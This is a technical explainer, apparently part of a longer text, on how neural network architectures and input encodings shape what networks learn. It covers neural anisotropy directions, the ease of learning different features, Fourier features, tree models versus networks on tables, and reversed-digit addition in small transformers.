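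Average pooling loses information because it shrinks some waves and then makes waves of different frequencies indistinguishable by keeping only some of the values. Let $m(f)$ be the factor by which averaging shrinks a wave of frequency $f$. If the label depends on that wave, the signal-to-noise ratio after pooling is proportional to

$$\frac{|m(f)|^2}{\sum_{f'} |m(f')|^2},$$

where the sum covers the other frequencies that pooling merges with $f$. When a layer averages pairs of values in a row of pixels, it merges waves of 1/8 and 3/8 of a cycle per pixel. The squared factors are 0.85 and 0.15. The ratio is therefore about 5.8 if the slower wave carries the label and 0.17 if the faster one does, which is a 34-fold difference.

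Learning can be slow even when a trainable filter in front of the pooling layer could undo the shrinkage exactly. In a linear model, the best possible accuracy is the same for every frequency, but the curvature of the loss is not. The curvature from the useful wave is proportional to $\epsilon^2 m(f)^2$, while the largest curvature from the noise is proportional to $\sigma^2 \max m^2$. The noise limits how large a step gradient descent can take without overshooting. If the useful wave has much less curvature, the number of steps needed to learn it is roughly proportional to $1/m(f)^2$. A wave that pooling shrinks to a tenth of its size therefore takes about 100 times as many steps to learn as one that passes at full strength. The shrinkage factor is squared for the same reason as in the example $(1,10)$, but here the rescaling happens inside the network.

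### Neural anisotropy directions

Wave patterns were a convenient choice, but an architecture's preferred directions may not be pure waves. The networks did about equally well on most random directions, presumably because a random direction mixes favoured and disfavoured patterns, so testing random directions doesn't reveal the preferred ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore devised a way to find them without training or data.

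Take two inputs with opposite labels that differ by a small step along $v$. To separate them, the network's output has to change along $v$, and the change is about $v^\top \nabla_x f$, where $\nabla_x f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Averaging over random starting weights $\theta$ gives the matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_x f_\theta(x)^\top\big],$$

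and for any threshold $\eta$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr_\theta\big[(v^\top \nabla_x f_\theta)^2 \ge \eta\big] \le \frac{v^\top G\,v}{\eta}.$$

If $v^\top G v$ is small, only a small share of weight settings make the output change much along $v$. The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are the eigenvectors of $G$, ordered from largest to smallest eigenvalue. The argument resembles the one about the prior probability of simple functions, but it applies to directions in input space instead of whole functions.

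To estimate the NADs, the researchers drew many networks with random weights and measured each one's input gradient at an arbitrary point. They raised and lowered one pixel at a time and recorded how the output changed. They then found the NADs by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to these gradients. The pixel changes had to be very large, at 100 units each, to give meaningful results, probably because smaller ones picked up local fluctuations of the function.

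Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The input has three pixels. A filter with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ slides over them and produces two values, and a pooling layer averages these:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(\theta_1 x_1 + (\theta_1+\theta_2)\,x_2 + \theta_2 x_3\big), \qquad G \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

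The eigenvectors are $(1,2,1)$, $(-1,0,1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$, with eigenvalues in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0. The pattern $(1,-1,1)$ gives an output of zero for any filter, so this network can't use it. Of the two patterns it can use, the network is biased towards $(1,2,1)$, which has the larger eigenvalue.

In an MLP, by contrast, $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it ranks no direction above another. Movahedi and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks of any depth, and also for convolutional networks without pooling or skip connections. This fits the experiment in which removing pooling equalised the accuracies. But $G$ is a coarse summary, and directions may still matter when $G$ ranks them equally, because a convolutional network without pooling still lacks an MLP's rotation symmetry.

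When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the linear tasks with $v$ set to each NAD in turn, the networks' accuracy fell steadily from the first NADs to the last, whereas it had not fallen steadily with frequency. The NADs of ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, combine many separate frequencies, and those of DenseNet-121 aren't ordered from low to high frequency. Low frequency therefore doesn't reliably predict what a particular image network learns easily. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the best of these networks on ordinary photographs, had the strongest directional preferences, while an MLP with three hidden layers generalised perfectly in every direction.

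More training data weakened the effect, and with enough of it ResNet-18 generalised perfectly wherever the useful direction came in the order. ResNet-18's preference is therefore a soft bias, unlike that of the three-pixel network, which could not detect one pattern at all.

### Marked and reflected photographs

The linear tasks are artificial, so the researchers also altered real photographs. In every CIFAR-10 training image, they replaced the content along a few chosen NADs with a faint marker that revealed the class. A linear classifier could separate the classes using the marker alone. They then tested a ResNet-18 on images without markers.

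When the marker lay along the first NADs, test accuracy was very low, so the network had learned little else that it could use. When it lay along the last NADs, the network was almost as accurate as if there had been no marker, even though the marker was equally strong and equally informative in both cases. The training data are underspecified here, since held-out images with the same markers couldn't show whether a network used the marker or the picture. The result may somewhat exaggerate the network's preference, because the ordinary test images still contain natural content along the marked directions, and that content could mislead the network more in some directions than in others.

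In another experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the coordinates in the NAD basis:

$$x' = U\,\mathrm{flip}(U^\top x),$$

where the columns of $U$ are the NADs. Whatever an image had along the first NAD moved to the last, and vice versa. They applied this to the training and test images alike. Applying it twice restores the original image, so it loses nothing. The networks still reached a training error of about 0%, but their test accuracy was much lower than on the original photographs. By the symmetry argument, the change would make no difference on average to an MLP trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights.

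The researchers take this as evidence that years of trial and error have produced architectures whose biases suit standard image datasets. This is reasonable, because rearranging the directions alone removed part of the networks' advantage. A convolutional network's success on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on data in another representation. An MLP's symmetry is no safer in general and can hurt performance on tables, where each column usually has its own meaning.

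Most of these experiments used correctly labelled data that a network could separate perfectly, and none used transformers. According to Movahedi and colleagues, later work connected the NADs to the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel on linear tasks, which fits with networks learning some directions slowly.

### The geometric invariance hypothesis

Movahedi and colleagues extended the idea to curved decision boundaries. In their introductory example, the two classes lie on separate concentric circles. The circles lie in a plane within a high-dimensional space, and the other dimensions contain only noise. An MLP can learn to separate the circles whatever the plane's orientation, but a ResNet-18 seldom generalises when that orientation is random.

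To see why, they compared two planes that shared an axis with a large value of $G$. In one plane, the second axis also had a large value, and the networks found a circular boundary. In the other plane, the second axis had a small value, and the networks missed the signal along it and used noise in other directions to fit the training labels.

They explain this by asking how $G$ changes as training begins. Linear regression shows the simplest case. The input gradient of $\theta^\top x$ is just $\theta$, so $G$ is $\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top]$, which starts as a multiple of the identity. Under gradient descent on squared error, its initial rate of change is proportional to

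$$-S, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $S$ records how much the training inputs vary in each direction. The labels drop out because the random weights have a mean of zero. They proved that the same holds approximately for a wide MLP with one hidden layer and many inputs. For a wide linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and pooling, the initial change is instead proportional to

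$$G\,S\,G.$$

The data can therefore affect the network's geometry only through $G$. In the three-pixel example, suppose the data vary equally in all directions. Then $S$ is a multiple of the identity, so $GSG$ is proportional to $G^2$, whose eigenvalues have the ratio 9 : 1 : 0. The initial preference of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 in the rate of change, and the rate is zero along the pattern that pooling erases.

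The geometric invariance hypothesis, which remains a conjecture, extends this from the first moment of training to the whole of it. Under it, a network's geometry changes only along directions in which $G$ was large at the start. The minus sign in the linear example reflects the loss of random responses along the data's directions, before the labels have had any average effect, which also limits what the initial calculation can explain.

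Several experiments support the hypothesis. As networks learned to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10 photographs, their geometry became more strongly correlated with $GSG$ early in training. In LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, this correlation was clearly higher than the one with $S$ alone, while in an MLP the two were nearly identical, as the theory predicts.

They also relabelled CIFAR-10 images by thresholding the image's component along one direction $u$, or the square or sine of that component. All the networks fitted the training labels, but test accuracy fell as $u$ moved to directions with smaller eigenvalues of $GSG$. It fell sooner for the more complex rules, so a complex boundary seems to need a direction with a larger eigenvalue. The trend also appeared on artificial data that varied almost equally in all directions, so structure in the photographs alone can't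 explain it.

Another experiment tested whether a feature's direction can outweigh its simplicity. Each input had a linear feature along a direction $u_1$, as in $\mathcal{D}(v)$, and a pair of concentric circles in a plane that the network favoured. Either feature was enough to predict the label. When $u_1$ had a large value of $G$, the networks relied entirely on the linear feature and did no better than chance with the circles alone. As the researchers moved $u_1$ to less favoured directions, the networks relied more on the circles, even though these are the more complex feature when measured by the number of linear pieces. In Shah and colleagues' slab experiments, by contrast, networks had always relied on the simplest feature. Movahedi and colleagues interpret their own result to mean that networks prefer simple features mainly when the features lie in comparably favoured directions,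 which would make the two findings compatible.

The word "invariance" is somewhat too strong. In one experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 to memorise random labels on data that varied mostly in disfavoured directions. The network had trouble fitting the labels, and its geometry barely changed. The difficulty appeared to go away with more training examples, but it came back when the researchers increased the batch size to keep the number of training steps the same. This suggests that the network changes slowly along disfavoured directions and that longer training can overcome this. The researchers describe the effect as a matter of degree. The effects on test accuracy were more persistent, remaining at learning rates from 0.001 to 1 and in a LeNet with as many training examples as parameters.

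The proofs cover only small networks at the start of training, and the experiments used small image collections and models with at most a few million parameters. For the tests on photographs, the researchers also removed the normalisation layers from ResNet-18 and the vision transformer. These layers rescale signals according to the variance of the data, which makes $G$ depend on the training set and harder to calculate. The practical gains were modest. Training ResNet-18 on the half of CIFAR-10 best aligned with $G$ gave 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for a random half.

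### The opposite preference in image generators

Networks that generate images have directional preferences too, but they seem to run the other way. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest. Its output has as many coordinates as the image, so Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, define the geometry using outputs instead of input gradients:

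$$G_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta(x,\sigma)\,F_\theta(x,\sigma)^\top\big],$$

where $F_\theta$ is a network with random weights and $\sigma$ is the noise level. They trained many small models, each on data that varied along a single direction. Both a convolutional network and a transformer reproduced the data best along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, whereas classifiers do best along those with large ones. The convolutional network was worst at low frequencies, the reverse of the usual spectral bias.

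One explanation comes from a linear model. Near the best solution, the average gradient is close to zero, so each step depends mostly on random differences between training batches. If the data lie along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the variance of these random steps is proportional to $\lambda$, so the weights fluctuate more around the best solution when $\lambda$ is large. When that randomness was removed, gradient descent learned almost all the directions equally fast.

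Floros and colleagues then rotated real images before training and rotated the generated ones back. They measured the distance between the distributions of generated and real images. For handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10 photographs, the match was closest when the rotation put the data's main variation along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. A model trained on unrotated digits often produced images with no digit, while one trained with the least favourable rotation produced too many images of the digit 1.

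The researchers point out that the classifier results aren't directly comparable with theirs, and they leave the apparent contradiction to be explained in future work. Their models were small, and they don't expect the distance measure to reflect how good the images look to a person.

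## Does a network always take a linear solution when one exists?

No, a convolutional network can ignore a feature that separates the classes perfectly and linearly, and fit the labels with a far more complicated feature instead. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reported this in 2021 as a counterexample to the common belief that deep networks separate data linearly whenever they can. The counterexample is valid, but it depends on noisy data and on a linear feature that lies in a direction the architecture handles badly. It also has more than one possible explanation.

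### Stacking two datasets in one image

A colour image has three channels, which hold the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The researchers combined two datasets by pairing images that had the same label, one from each dataset, and stacking the channels of each pair into a single image. A network can then classify every example using either original image alone.

At least one part always came from $\mathcal{D}(v)$, the family of noisy images whose label depends only on the direction $v$. The researchers set $v$ to one of the architecture's NADs, so they could move the feature from directions along which the network separates data easily (early NADs) to those along which it does so poorly (late NADs).

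To find out which part a trained network used, they set one part of every test image to zero. If accuracy stays near 100%, the remaining part is enough for the network. If accuracy falls to about 50%, the network learned nothing useful from the remaining part.

### Two linear features

In the first experiment, both parts were linear. Each image had two channels of 32 × 32 pixels. The useful feature had a strength of $\epsilon_1 = 1$ in the first channel and $\epsilon_2 = 0.5$ in the second, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ in all other directions. The training and test sets each had 10,000 images, and the plots show averages over three random seeds.

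If we measure only the two useful directions, every positive example lies at $(1, 0.5)$ and every negative one at $(-1, -0.5)$. A linear classifier with weights $a$ and $b$, scaled so that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, has the same margin on every example:

$$\text{margin} = a + 0.5\,b \;\le\; \sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12.$$

| Features used | Weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1 |
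| Second only | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Both, in the best proportion | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.12 |

All three classifiers label every held-out image correctly, but they differ in how large a disturbance they can withstand. Using both features increases the margin by only 12% over the stronger feature alone, while using only the weaker feature loses more than half of the available margin.

The MLP had 100% test accuracy wherever the features lay in the NAD ranking. Its boundary depended mostly on the stronger feature, and the boundary's tilt didn't appear to change with the features' directions, as we would expect from rotation symmetry.

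How ResNet-18 used the two features depended on their directions. When both lay along early NADs, it used them in roughly the proportion that gives the largest margin. For many other pairs, it used only the feature with the earlier NAD, and its boundary ran parallel to the other feature's direction, sometimes even when the ignored feature was twice as strong. When both features lay along late NADs, accuracy fell even on complete test images, although the training loss was close to zero. LeNet showed the same pattern.

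A linear model without noise shows how a network can neglect the stronger feature. Suppose an early layer multiplies the two features by $m_1$ and $m_2$, and gradient descent trains a linear classifier after it from zero weights. Each factor counts twice, as in the example $(1,10)$, so the weights on the original inputs are proportional to

$$\big(m_1^2\,\epsilon_1,\;\; m_2^2\,\epsilon_2\big).$$

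With $m_1 = m_2 = 1$, this gives $(1, 0.5)$, the classifier with the largest margin. With $m_1 = 0.1$ and $m_2 = 1$, it gives $(0.01, 0.5)$, and the margin falls to 0.52. Shrinking the stronger feature to a tenth of its size therefore makes the classifier almost ignore it.

Setting a channel to zero can give a different result from shuffling a feature between examples, which is what Shah and colleagues did in their slab experiments. For example, the classifier with the largest margin is $0.89x_1 + 0.45x_2$. If we set the first feature to zero, the second still contributes 0.22 with the correct sign, so the classifier is always right. If we shuffle the first feature instead, its contribution of ±0.89 always outweighs the 0.22, and accuracy falls to 50%. Shuffling therefore suggests that the classifier uses only the first feature, although zeroing shows that either is enough. A weakness of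 zeroing is that blank channels never occur in training, but the researchers also plotted the decision boundary, so their conclusions about the two linear features don't depend on zeroing alone.

### A linear feature beside photographs

The second experiment paired a linear feature with a complicated one. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into two classes, with planes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in the other. This split is arbitrary and separates cars from trucks, so no simple visual rule describes it. They added a fourth channel from $\mathcal{D}(v)$, with $\epsilon = 1$, to the three colour channels. They trained on 50,000 of these images, tested on 10,000 and again averaged over three seeds. The table shows which part of the image each network relied on.

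| Network | Noise $\sigma$ | Linear feature along an early NAD | Linear feature along a late NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3 | linear channel | linear channel |
| LeNet | 1 | linear channel | photographs |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | linear channel | photographs |

The convolutional networks switched rather suddenly as the linear feature moved down the ranking. They used one part or the other, although a combination would also have fitted the labels. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues leave the reason for the switch to future work.

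The switch to photographs lowered test accuracy, because the networks couldn't classify new photographs perfectly, while the linear channel allows perfect classification. An ordinary held-out test could therefore show that training hadn't found the best predictor. Shah and colleagues' networks also lost accuracy when the simple feature was sometimes uninformative, but that was because they relied on the simple feature instead of the complex one.

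The networks had enough training data to find the linear rule. In the fourth channel, $y = v \cdot x$ holds exactly for every image, so 1,024 examples, one for each pixel, are normally enough to solve for $v$ as a system of linear equations, and the networks had almost 49 times as many.

### Chosen noise, three seeds and artificial data

The researchers say that they set the noise levels to obtain "a clear phase transition" between the two behaviours. That is fine for a counterexample, because a single reliable case refutes the claim that networks always take the linear solution. But we can't infer from it how often networks pass over linear solutions, or where in the ranking the switch would normally occur. LeNet and ResNet-18 also had different amounts of noise, so we can't compare the two architectures by where they switch.

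Three seeds are few, but far from the switch they are enough, because an average accuracy near 50% or 100% is possible only if all three networks behave alike. Near the switch, an average of 67% could mean that each network makes partial use of a channel, or that one uses it fully and two don't use it at all. The results are therefore better evidence that both behaviours occur than of how individual networks change from one to the other.

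The fourth channel is also mostly noise, which makes it very unlike a natural image. However, ResNet-18 had already given a similar result in 2020, on photographs that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues marked along late NADs. That experiment added no noise, so nobody had to choose a noise level. The 2021 paper describes its finding as the first known of its kind, but the 2020 result is close to it.

How much this matters for unaltered photographs is less clear. Movahedi and colleagues removed directions from CIFAR-10 images along which the images varied a lot but the untrained network responded weakly, then trained on what was left. Accuracy fell less than when they removed random directions that accounted for a similar amount of variation. This suggests that image networks make little use of the directions they initially respond to weakly, though those directions may simply contain less information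 about the classes.

### Later tests and vision transformers

The closest later test is by Movahedi and colleagues, who set a linear feature against a pair of concentric circles. One of them, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, also worked on the 2021 paper, so this replication isn't entirely independent. Both features were in the same single-channel image, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on stacking channels.

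They ran each setting five times and included a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as a sequence. Like the convolutional networks, the transformer moved gradually from the linear feature to the circles, whereas the switch in 2021 was sudden. Attention therefore doesn't remove the effect. The transformer's matrix $G$ of input gradients had a periodic structure and a wide range of eigenvalues, much like ResNet-18's.

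*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) appears to show the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned nine convolutional networks and four vision transformers on joined images of digits and vehicles, like those of Shah and colleagues. All thirteen networks reached 100% accuracy on matched pairs. When the researchers randomised the vehicles, twelve networks kept an accuracy of at least 99.6%, but when they randomised the digits, these twelve fell to between 48% and 49%. The other network, a large transformer called ViT-L/16, scored 95.7% with random vehicles and 52.8% with random digits, so it too relied mainly on the digit.

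These results don't contradict the 2021 paper, because Pinto and colleagues never moved the digit into a direction that the networks handle badly. A digit is large, bright and free of noise, so almost any image network can detect it easily. Pinto and colleagues also acknowledge that defining complexity is subjective, and assume that the part with more colours, shapes and textures requires more complex features. In their images, the digit is probably both visually simpler and easier to learn than the photograph. The 2021 experiment is informative because it separates visual simplicity from ease of learning.

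### Three explanations

The most direct explanation is that the simplicity bias fails. If "simple" means a decision boundary with few linear pieces, it does fail in these convolutional networks. A linear boundary was available and the MLP learned it, but the convolutional networks learned something else.

Noise and limited training data help explain why a network might miss the linear feature, since removing the noise or adding examples helped convolutional networks with the linear tasks of 2020. But they don't prevent every network from using the feature, because in 2021 the MLP used it with the same noise and the same number of images as ResNet-18.

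A rough calculation shows how visible the feature was. Multiply each training image in the fourth channel by its label and take the average. The signal in this average has length 1, while the remaining noise has a length of about

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1{,}023}}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 0.14\,\sigma.$$

If we use the average as the weights of a linear classifier, its accuracy on new images is about $\Phi\big(1/(0.14\,\sigma^2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 78% with $\sigma = 3$, the level used for ResNet-18, and practically 100% with $\sigma = 1$, the level used for LeNet. LeNet therefore did not learn a feature that simple averaging would have found. The same noise can prevent one architecture from learning a feature that another learns easily, so any full explanation has to include the architecture.

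Perhaps networks do favour simple solutions, but simplicity depends on the architecture. A late NAD would then be a complicated feature for ResNet-18, even though we can write it as a single weighted sum. This idea fits all of these experiments, but it may fit them too easily, because it can't be false if we call a feature simple for a network whenever the network uses it.

One definition of NADs has this problem. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, order the directions by how many examples a network needs to learn each linear predictor. It is then true by definition that early NADs are easier to learn. The substantive claim is that we can work out the order before training. For a target function $g$ with values 1 and −1, they calculate its alignment with the untrained network,

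$$\alpha(g) = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,g(x)\,\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\,\big] \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the initial weights. The alignment is large when one small change to the weights can raise the output on many positive examples and lower it on many negative ones. Convolutional networks did better on linear predictors with higher alignment. This result could have come out otherwise, so it gives the idea of architecture-dependent simplicity some real content.

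In the second experiment, the linear rule and the photographs give every training image the same label, so their alignments on those images are identical. To compare them, we would have to pair the fourth channel with photographs at random, so that the two rules disagree about half the time. We could then predict, before training on matched pairs, where in the NAD ranking a network should switch. The prediction might still be poor, because alignment is better at ranking similar tasks than at predicting accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks did much better than their linear approximations on linear predictors, but worse on tasks built from the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel.

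A simpler experiment would be to train each convolutional network on the fourth channel alone, with the same noise and the same 50,000 examples, to see whether it can learn the linear solution. The 2021 paper doesn't report this comparison, and the main linear tasks from 2020 used only 10,000 examples. If a network fails, its use of the photographs reveals little about which of two learnable features it would choose. If it succeeds but ignores the channel when photographs are present, it prefers the feature with the more complex boundary.

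Repeating both versions with more data would show whether the preference lasts. If the switch moves steadily towards later NADs and eventually disappears, the preference came from a shortage of data. If the switch settles at a particular NAD, the network has a lasting preference. The learning curves for the separate parts would also measure how difficult each part is, independently of which one the network uses when it has both. Marty and colleagues used measurements of this kind to predict when a small MLP would change features.

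If such predictions succeed, the simplicity bias would mean that networks learn what is easy for their architecture. That claim is testable once we measure ease separately, but it doesn't imply that a network will find the rule with the shortest description or the straightest boundary.

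## How do encodings of positions, tables, numbers and text change the learned function?

Ordinary choices of encoding can change what a network learns as much as the artificial rotations did. A network given raw pixel coordinates learns a blurred picture, and a small transformer can learn addition from fewer examples if we reverse the digits of the answers. An encoding can change how much information is available, how complex the target function is in the new coordinates, or how easily gradient descent finds that function. Most of the encodings below keep all the information, so their effects come from the other two changes.

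### Positions and Fourier features

A coordinate MLP takes the position of a single pixel, as two numbers between 0 and 1, and outputs that pixel's colour, whereas an image network usually takes a whole picture as input. After training on one picture, the coordinate MLP's weights store an approximate copy of it, and it can output a colour for any position, including positions between pixels. Researchers use the same method for three-dimensional shapes and scenes.

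With raw coordinates, the copy is blurred. Edges and fine textures are high-frequency functions of position, and because of spectral bias an MLP learns these extremely slowly. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, solved this by replacing each position $v$ with a list of waves:

$$\gamma(v) = \big[\cos(2\pi B v),\ \sin(2\pi B v)\big].$$

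Each row of the matrix $B$ sets the frequency and direction of one wave. The entries are random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and they stay fixed during training. With 256 rows, the network receives 512 numbers instead of two.

Suppose the picture consists of 20 vertical stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, and one of the rows has this frequency and direction. The brightness is then a linear function of two of the inputs, so the wave is easy to learn, as on the flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. The mapping makes the target simpler in the new coordinates and therefore easier to optimise, but it adds no information, since the waves are functions of the position.

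The neural tangent kernel shows what $\sigma$ does. For an MLP with these inputs, the kernel depends only on the dot product of the two encoded positions. Divided by the number of waves $m$, this is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(2\pi\, b_j\cdot(v-v')\big) \;\approx\; e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\lVert v-v'\rVert^2},$$

where $b_j$ is the $j$-th row of $B$. The result depends only on how far apart the positions are, so the network treats all parts of the picture alike. An MLP with raw coordinates doesn't. In one test, it fitted a bump centred at zero but struggled with the same bump elsewhere.

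Increasing $\sigma$ makes this similarity fall faster with distance. A spatially narrower kernel has a wider frequency spectrum, with larger eigenvalues for high frequencies, so the network learns fine detail sooner. Tancik and colleagues used 512 × 512 pixel images and trained on every second pixel in each direction. By the formula above, neighbouring training pixels have a similarity of 0.9997 when $\sigma = 1$, 0.97 when $\sigma = 10$ and 0.05 when $\sigma = 100$. At $\sigma = 100$, the network can fit each training pixel almost independently of its neighbours. Little then constrains the colours of the pixels in between, so the interpolated image looks noisy.

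The researchers chose $\sigma$ on one set of pictures and tested it on another. The best values were 10 for photographs and 14 for images of text. The table shows accuracy on held-out pixels as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error falls to a tenth.

| Input to the MLP | Photographs | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
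| One wave frequency per axis | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Many frequencies, along the axes only | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Random Fourier features | 25.57 | 30.47 |

Random Fourier features typically cut the squared error to about a quarter for photographs and a sixteenth for text. They also gave the best results on the other tasks tested, including brain scans and three-dimensional scenes. An encoding that used waves along the axes did worse on patterns at other angles, so it builds in a preference for certain directions, much as pooling does.

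This is also an example of underspecification, because many curves can fit the same samples and the encoding largely determines which one the network learns. When the researchers fitted a one-dimensional signal from 32 samples, giving high frequencies more weight in the encoding kept lowering the training error, but the held-out error fell and then rose. Gradient descent didn't correct a poor encoding even when the researchers trained the frequencies along with the weights. The frequencies hardly changed, and the results didn't improve.

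Later work still uses Fourier features, although there are now many alternatives. *SuperF* (2025) uses them to combine several low-resolution images into a sharper one. *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (2026), the winning entry in a competition to predict air flow over an aircraft, uses them to capture the abrupt changes at shock waves, with settings chosen by validation. Two other approaches, described in *Recurrent Sinusoidal INRs for Efficient High-Fidelity Representation* (2026), are to use sine waves as the activation function and to look up learned features in a grid or hash table. The choice of frequencies remains a weakness, according to *Content-Aware Frequency Encoding for Implicit Neural Representations with Fourier-Chebyshev Features* (2026). *Grids Often Outperform Implicit Neural Representations at Compressing Dense Signals* (2025) reports that plain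 grids often store pictures better than networks do.

### Tables with rotated columns

Decision trees use the separate meaning of each column in a table. A tree applies a series of tests, each on a single column, such as whether age is above 40, and gives the same output for every row that reaches the same end point. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine many such trees.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four neural networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training examples from each in the main comparison. They tried about 400 hyperparameter settings per model and dataset, and the tree methods were better on average however many were tried. The gap was smaller in most of the comparisons with 50,000 examples.

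To find out why, they randomly rotated the numerical columns in both the training and test data. The networks then overtook the trees, and among the networks, an MLP with residual connections overtook a transformer designed for tables.

After the data was rotated, the MLP with residual connections was about as accurate as before, as we would expect from the rotation symmetry of MLPs, while the other models got worse. Testing whether age is above 40 now requires a weighted sum of all the rotated columns. A tree can only approximate the resulting slanted boundary with a staircase of many small cuts. The rotation keeps all the information but makes the target far more complex for a tree.

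Rotation symmetry is a disadvantage on ordinary tables because many columns are useless. A tree can ignore a useless column by not splitting on it, but a learner with rotation symmetry has to discover from the data which directions matter. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a proof by Andrew Ng that the number of examples such a learner needs can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. In their experiments, adding columns of random noise widened the gap between the MLP-like networks and the other models, and removing the least useful columns narrowed it.

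### Smoothing the labels

Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested whether networks miss irregular patterns. They kept the five most important columns of each dataset and smoothed the training labels, replacing each with a weighted average of the labels of similar examples. Even slight smoothing made the tree methods markedly less accurate, but it barely affected the networks.

Unlike a rotation, smoothing removes information by erasing fine detail from the labels. The trees evidently needed that detail to predict well. The networks lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that they had made little use of it. For example, on two columns of a dataset about electricity, a random forest reached 85% test accuracy and an MLP 80%. The forest had learned irregular changes over time that the MLP missed. Both models used default settings, and the researchers say it is hard but not impossible to find settings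 that let a network learn such patterns. They suggest that encoding each number as a set of waves, much like Fourier features, may help networks with tables by making these patterns easier to learn.

### Models pre-trained on tables

In April 2025, the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) listed better handling of high-frequency data among the reasons trees kept their advantage. That advantage has since shrunk or disappeared on many datasets. In March 2026, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stated that tabular foundation models frequently outperform boosted trees on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

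A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on a huge number of tables. We give it a new table's labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it outputs the missing labels without changing its weights. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) names TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as the best of these models and estimates that such models trained on 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows.

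The 2022 results therefore apply to networks trained from scratch on each table, not to neural networks in general. Pre-training can supply a bias that suits tables, perhaps including a tendency to treat each column as having its own meaning. We could test this by applying a rotation that mixes the columns. If the pre-trained models rely on the original columns, they should lose accuracy, as trees do.

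### Writing sums backwards

A language model writes an answer from left to right, and each piece can depend on earlier pieces but not on later ones. This is awkward for addition, because carries move from right to left. Compare these two sums:

$$457 + 542 = 999, \qquad 458 + 542 = 1000.$$

Adding 1 to the last digit of the first number changes every digit of the answer. The model has to use all six digits to write even the first digit of the answer correctly.

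The second answer written backwards is 0001. The first step is 8 + 2 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. The next two steps, 5 + 4 + 1 and 4 + 5 + 1, also equal 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1 each time. The last carry gives the final 1. Each step needs only two digits and a carry. The carry doesn't appear in the text, but the model can compute it from the previous column. If 5 and 4 gave a 0, the carry is 1, and if they gave a 9, the carry is 0.

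Reversing the digits of the answer keeps all the information, but lets the model use the lower digits when it writes the higher ones. The function it has to compute at each step is therefore simpler.

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add two numbers of up to three digits. With 10,000 examples, accuracy was 87.18% in the ordinary format and 99.97% in the reversed one. In the reversed format, the model needed only about 2,500 examples to add almost perfectly.

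The comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers also put a marker at the start and end of each reversed example. They had found that padding numbers to a fixed length helped in both formats and that a marker could replace the padding, so some of the improvement may come from the marker.

The reversed format was also not always better. When the researchers removed every training example with a 5 in the units place, the model trained on reversed answers got 66% of such sums right, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary format. Having a simpler function to learn for each step didn't guarantee that the model would handle an unfamiliar digit correctly.

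### When reversal doesn't help

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for sums of four numbers. A transformer of about the same size learned faster from answers written in the usual digit order than from reversed ones. In both formats it learned the highest digit first and the units digit last, and larger models followed the same order.

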